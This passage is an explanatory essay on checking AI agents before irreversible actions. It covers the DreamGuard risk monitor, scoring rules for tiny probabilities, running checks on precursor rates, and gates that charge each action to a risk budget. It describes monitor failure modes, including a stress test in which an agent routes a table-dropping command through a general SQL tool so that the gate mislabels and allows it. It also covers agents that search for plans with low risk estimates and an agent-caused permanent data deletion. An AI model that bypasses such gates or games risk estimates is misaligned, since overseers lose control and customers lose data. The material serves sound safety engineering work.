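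Some developers train a small, separate model to watch the agent and estimate its risk before each action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to catch dangers that develop over several steps. For example, an agent might leak an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link, even though each step looks routine.

DreamGuard keeps a compact summary of the run so far. When the agent proposes an action, a small world model predicts how the summary would change. DreamGuard uses this prediction to calculate one score for the danger of the action itself and another for danger building up over the run. It combines the first score with two running averages of the second, so that the total is high if any of the three is high. It then allows, holds or blocks the action. A call takes about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with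 more than five seconds for some guardrails that reason in words, so a company could use DreamGuard to check every action.

DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unseen unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, its safety rate was 72.92% and it preserved 90.38% of the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the guardrails tested.

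A predictor that catches three-quarters of dangerous actions is useful, but it can't bring a plan that is far over the limit back within it. If the database agent's risk were 10⁻⁵ per action, stopping 75% of catastrophes would leave a risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 25 times the limit. The predictor would have to stop 99% of them to meet the limit of 10⁻⁷. At the false-alarm rates on the four benchmarks, it would also needlessly interrupt between 18 and 147 of the agent's 500 migrations a year.

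DreamGuard's scores aren't estimates that the company could compare with 10⁻⁷, either. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by applying a conformal method to safe runs, which controls how often the predictor interrupts a safe run but doesn't limit how often it misses a catastrophe. They calibrated the thresholds on SafetyDrift alone and suggest recalibrating with data from the setting where the predictor will be used. For the database agent, that data would include plenty of safe runs for setting the false-alarm rate, but it might include no permanent losses from which to measure the miss rate.

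## Checking an estimate and deciding whether to act

A company with a risk estimate to compare with 10⁻⁷ still has to check whether the estimate is accurate, and counting catastrophes won't help much. If the database agent's risk is 10⁻⁷ per action, it has a 99.9% chance of going a year without a loss. If the risk is a hundred times higher, the chance is still 90.5%, so a year without a loss is little evidence for either figure.

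### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

The assessor can test her method on events whose probability she knows. For example, she could add a failure to the storage simulator that happens when three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 all fall below 0.005. Its probability is 0.005³, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, and importance sampling or splitting should give a figure close to that. The test is more realistic if a colleague plants the failure without telling her where it is. If her search misses the planted failure, it could just as easily have missed the real failures at very low load.

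Good test events are harder to find for language models. Yang and colleagues would have needed about 10¹¹ runs to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by direct sampling, so they mostly tested for the appearance of a single word. They consider building events that are at once realistic, rare and verifiable a separate research topic. A method that accurately estimates the probability of a single word can handle rarity, but it may still misjudge the probability of a deletion that takes twenty steps.

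Precursors and near misses can be used to test the model as well as the method. A model that gives a probability of catastrophe also gives probabilities for milder events, some of which happen often enough to be counted in logs. In the simulator, stress exceeds 3 about 13.5 times in 10,000 actions. If the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, stress will exceed 3 about 32 times. So even if no loss has occurred, a year of logs can reveal this error, which makes a loss eleven times as likely.

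In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) found an error of this kind in forecasts of how many tokens an AI system would use. An upper bound that assumed normally distributed errors should have covered 95% of cases but covered only 92%, so overruns were 60% more common than planned. A conformal margin covered 95.2%. But a precursor check only works for disasters that give some warning, and the PocketOS deletion gave none.

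A second method helps if it can fail in a different way from the first. Suppose the assessor also runs splitting, with a score based on the number of surviving copies. It should find the losses at both very low and high load and give about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The disagreement with importance sampling would lead her to the missed region. But both methods run on the same simulator and share its model error. To check for this, she could ask the storage engineers for a separate estimate built from the failure rates of disks, replication and backup jobs.

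### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing methods on events of known probability requires a score. Squared error, a common choice for ordinary probabilities, fails for very small ones because it barely penalizes underestimating them by a large factor. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10⁻⁷, the squared error is only about 10⁻¹⁰, even though an agent that relied on this estimate could exceed its limit a hundredfold. Estimating 1.1% for an event with a probability of 1% gives a squared error ten thousand times as large.

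Wu and Hilton used a score based on the Itakura–Saito divergence, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

| True probability | Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 94 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 | 2 |

The loss is 26 times as large for the hundredfold underestimate as for the hundredfold overestimate, which suits a safety limit. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an assessor minimizes her expected loss by reporting her honest estimate.

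An estimate of zero makes this loss infinite, so one failed search can swamp every other result. Parulekar and Liu avoid this with a more general loss:

loss = ∫ from p to q of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate by the same factor. Underestimates and overestimates count about equally at α = 1.5, and underestimates count more above that. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 0 gives squared error, apart from a constant factor. The choice of α can change which method comes out best, so the company should choose it before seeing the results.

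Yang and colleagues use quantile log error, which is easier to interpret. They repeat each estimate many times, measure how many orders of magnitude each one is from the truth, and report the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. They prefer this to relative squared error, where an underestimate can never count for more than 1 but an estimate a hundred times too high counts for 9,801. A few huge overestimates can then dominate the average, and a modest number of repeats may miss them. Quantile log error treats overestimates and underestimates alike and leaves out the worst 5% of estimates, so a company with a risk limit should also check how low the lowest estimates were.

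### Monitoring the agent in use

After the agent is deployed, the assessor can keep comparing predicted precursors with observed ones. She will want to do this every day, but if she repeats an ordinary 5% significance test daily and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%.

A test that stays valid however often she looks works like a running bet against the model. Before each action, she records the predicted probability r of a precursor. Let R be the sum of these predictions so far, S the number of precursors observed, and k the factor by which she suspects the predictions are too low. She tracks

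M = k^S × e^(−(k−1)R)

M starts at 1. Each action multiplies it by e^(−(k−1)r), and by a further k if a precursor occurs. If the true probability of a precursor is p, the average multiplier is e^(−(k−1)r) × (1 + (k − 1)p), which is at most 1 whenever p is no higher than r. So if the model is right or too pessimistic, M does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Besanson uses the same inequality to bound an agent's total overspending, no matter when its run stops.

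For the database agent, the precursor could be stress above 3, with k = 2. Over a year, R is 13.5. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, S will be around 32 and M around 6,000, and M will pass 20 after four or five months on average. If the simulator is right, M will probably end the year near 0.02. Counting stress above 2 instead, with k = 1.5, would reveal this error about three times as fast because such events are more common. But they are less extreme than the events that cause serious losses, so a model could predict them well and still be wrong about the tail.

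The agent may choose its next action based on earlier ones, as long as each r is a valid bound given everything known at that moment. When M passes 20, the company should stop the irreversible actions until someone has explained the excess precursors. If the log shows far fewer precursors than predicted, that also needs an explanation, since the logging may have broken.

### The database agent's total

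The simulator's figure for a deletion, 10⁻⁷, is right at the limit, so any upward correction rules the deletion out.

| Step | Probability of loss per action | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's estimate | 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| Add the missed losses at very low load | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times |
| Allow for a spread 10% wider | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 times |
| Add the chance that the simulator is unsound | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 times |

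The last step adds 10⁻⁶, from a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator is unsound and a 1 in 1,000 risk per action if it is. Over the year, the agent would have about a 2.4% chance of losing customer records, 24 times the budget. The multiple is lower than for a single action because an unsound simulator affects all the actions at once. If the agent had found its plan by searching for a low estimate, the assessor would also have to allow for that.

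Two of these corrections are guesses, but the decision doesn't depend on them. If the wider spread has only a 50% chance of being right, the total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the standard deviation were known to be exactly 1, the total would still be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Even without either guess, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Suppose that before the agent drops a table, the company copies it to a second storage provider and keeps the copy for 90 days. The records are then permanently lost only if the copy also fails. If the copy fails in 1 of every 100 cases where the records would otherwise be lost, the risk falls to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, a third of the limit. If shared causes of failure raise that rate to 1 in 10, the risk is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still above the limit.

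To stay within the limit, the copy must fail in at most 1 of 33 such cases, and the company can test for that. By the rule of three, about 100 restore drills without a failure would support that bound, and a small team could run them in a few weeks. Supporting 10⁻⁷ directly would take 30 million actions without a failure, which is too many to observe in practice. Making the action reversible also lowers the actual risk, which a more precise estimate would not do.

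The drills have to imitate the circumstances in which the records would be lost, which is difficult because some of the causes are ones nobody has thought of. Suppose the copy fails in 1 of 100 losses from causes the simulator covers but in 1 of 10 losses from unknown causes. The risk is then 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, just over the limit. The company should therefore make the copy as different from the original as it can, with another provider, separate credentials that the agent never holds, and a deletion date that the agent can't bring forward. The PocketOS backups had no such separation. Someone also has to notice a wrong deletion within the 90 days.

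### When the estimate is too high or too uncertain

If an action has no affordable backup, the company can refuse it. For most deletions, the only downside is that the data continues to take up storage. But keeping the table can carry its own risk, which the assessor should estimate too.

Asking a person works if they know something the agent doesn't. Nobody can tell from a command whether its chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵, but an engineer may know whether another team still uses the table or whether last night's restore succeeded. Ten thousand actions a year is about 40 per working day, and someone who approves that many similar requests is likely to stop reading them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest limiting how many approvals a person can give and counting them against a separate allowance, so that they don't enlarge the budget. In their simulated purchasing fleet, a burst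 of orders used up the budget and blocked later ones. Allowing up to 50 approved orders per period restored 93% of the later traffic and added $75,000 of recorded exposure.

The company can also have the agent take fewer irreversible actions, since many purges can wait and some tables never need deleting. Cutting these actions from 10,000 a year to 300 would raise each one's share of the yearly risk budget to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, just enough to cover the total calculated above.

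Gathering more evidence is worthwhile when a plausible result would change the decision. Finding out whether a delete command can reach the backups might change it, and could take an afternoon. Another billion runs of the storage simulator would not change the decision, since sampling error is the smallest problem here.

### Gates that charge each action to a budget

Several proposals from 2026 automate part of this decision with a gate, software that sits between the agent and its tools and deducts from a budget before each action. A gate can enforce a budget much better than a penalty in the agent's objective. In Besanson's simulations, a penalty tuned to meet a spending budget on average exceeded it in 91.5% of runs, while a hard gate never exceeded it. But forecasts of token use can improve quickly because the number of tokens a step used is known as soon as it finishes, whereas forecasts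 of permanent data loss get no such feedback.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, May 2026) borrows its approach from insurance. The agent has no credentials for the database and can only propose actions to a gate. For each proposal, the gate calculates a reserve, which is an upper estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than a fixed safe default. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the gate deducts it and issues a token for that one action, which becomes invalid if the database changes before the action runs. If the reserve doesn't fit, the gate carries out the safe default. It logs a command to drop a table instead of running it, does a dry run of a change to rows, and turns a large payment into a draft for a person to approve.

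The guarantee is another union bound. Suppose the loss from action s exceeds its reserve with probability at most αₛ, and these allowances add up to at most α. Then with probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed total reserves. The proof assumes the reserves are valid, which leaves a large gap for rare catastrophes. Chen's tests set α at 0.05. Spread evenly over 10,000 actions, that allows each one a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of exceeding its reserve. The database agent's risk of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ is smaller than this, so a reserve of zero would satisfy the condition, and the gate could approve every deletion while the agent was 33 times over its limit. Setting α to 0.001 would close the gap, but the company would then need reserves that are valid at 10⁻⁷, which again requires estimating very small probabilities.

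In Chen's database tests, which replayed 360 sequences of proposals from three language models, losses depended heavily on the size of the budget. There were no losses with budgets of up to 5,250 units. At 6,500, enough to cover the reserve for dropping a table, the gate allowed the destructive command in 53% of sequences, and the average loss rose to about $947. In a live test with a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs, but a budget that can never cover the reserve for dropping a table amounts to a ban on the command.

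The gate also relies on correct labels. In one stress test, the agent sent a command to drop a table through a general-purpose SQL tool. The gate classified it as an ordinary external request, counted it as 230 units instead of 1,000, and let it run. Chen fixed this by having the gate parse the command before assigning units to it.

A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proves a similar result for the total risk charge. Its main assumption is that, with high probability, the upper estimates hold for all the evaluated actions at once. Ordinary conformal prediction generally can't ensure this when the agent reacts to the charges, because the actions it then chooses no longer resemble the calibration cases. This is the same problem as an agent searching for a low estimate, but it occurs inside the gate.

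Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured what happens when the charges are wrong. When charges were half the correct level, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, with no warning in the ledger. Charges at four times the correct level were safe but let through only 5% of the proposed value, an obvious failure. When the event that triggered the orders also cut the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. A backup that fails for the same reason as the live data would cause the same kind of error. They also set each charge at the 95th percentile of the action's loss, so a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would add nothing to it.

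*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) monitors an AI system from outside instead of counting each action against a risk budget. It estimates how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and models, and restricts any of the three that seems likely to exceed its own budget, for example by turning off code execution. Under its main safety theorem, all three budgets hold over T steps with probability at least 1 − δ if two conditions are met. The estimated probability of each violation, plus the largest amount by which that estimate could be too low, must not exceed that violation's share of δ, and the shares must add up to at most δ.

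With equal shares, each is δ/(3T). For a δ of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the estimates could be too low by at most that much. This is stricter than the database agent's limit per action. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that calibration this good isn't automatic and has to be established for each deployment. A company could still use either design to keep a shared account, stop the agent from bypassing it and fall back on something harmless, but it would have to get the probabilities from another source.

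### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can judge a written risk estimate only if it states:

- the event, the period and the unit of exposure, including what counts as permanent;
- the test record, with the number of independent trials and how they differ from live use;
- the nominal model, the data behind it, and the known ways of failing that it leaves out;
- the simulation method, the number of runs and failures, and how the assessor searched for other failure regions;
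- how the method did on events of known probability, including its worst underestimate;
- each allowance for model error, with guesses marked as guesses, and the total if they are wrong by a factor of ten;
- the causes that could affect many actions at once, or defeat an action and its backup together;
- who made the estimate, how many plans the agent considered, and whether it could consult the estimator while choosing;
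- the precursors the company will count, their predicted rates, and the result that will stop the agent.
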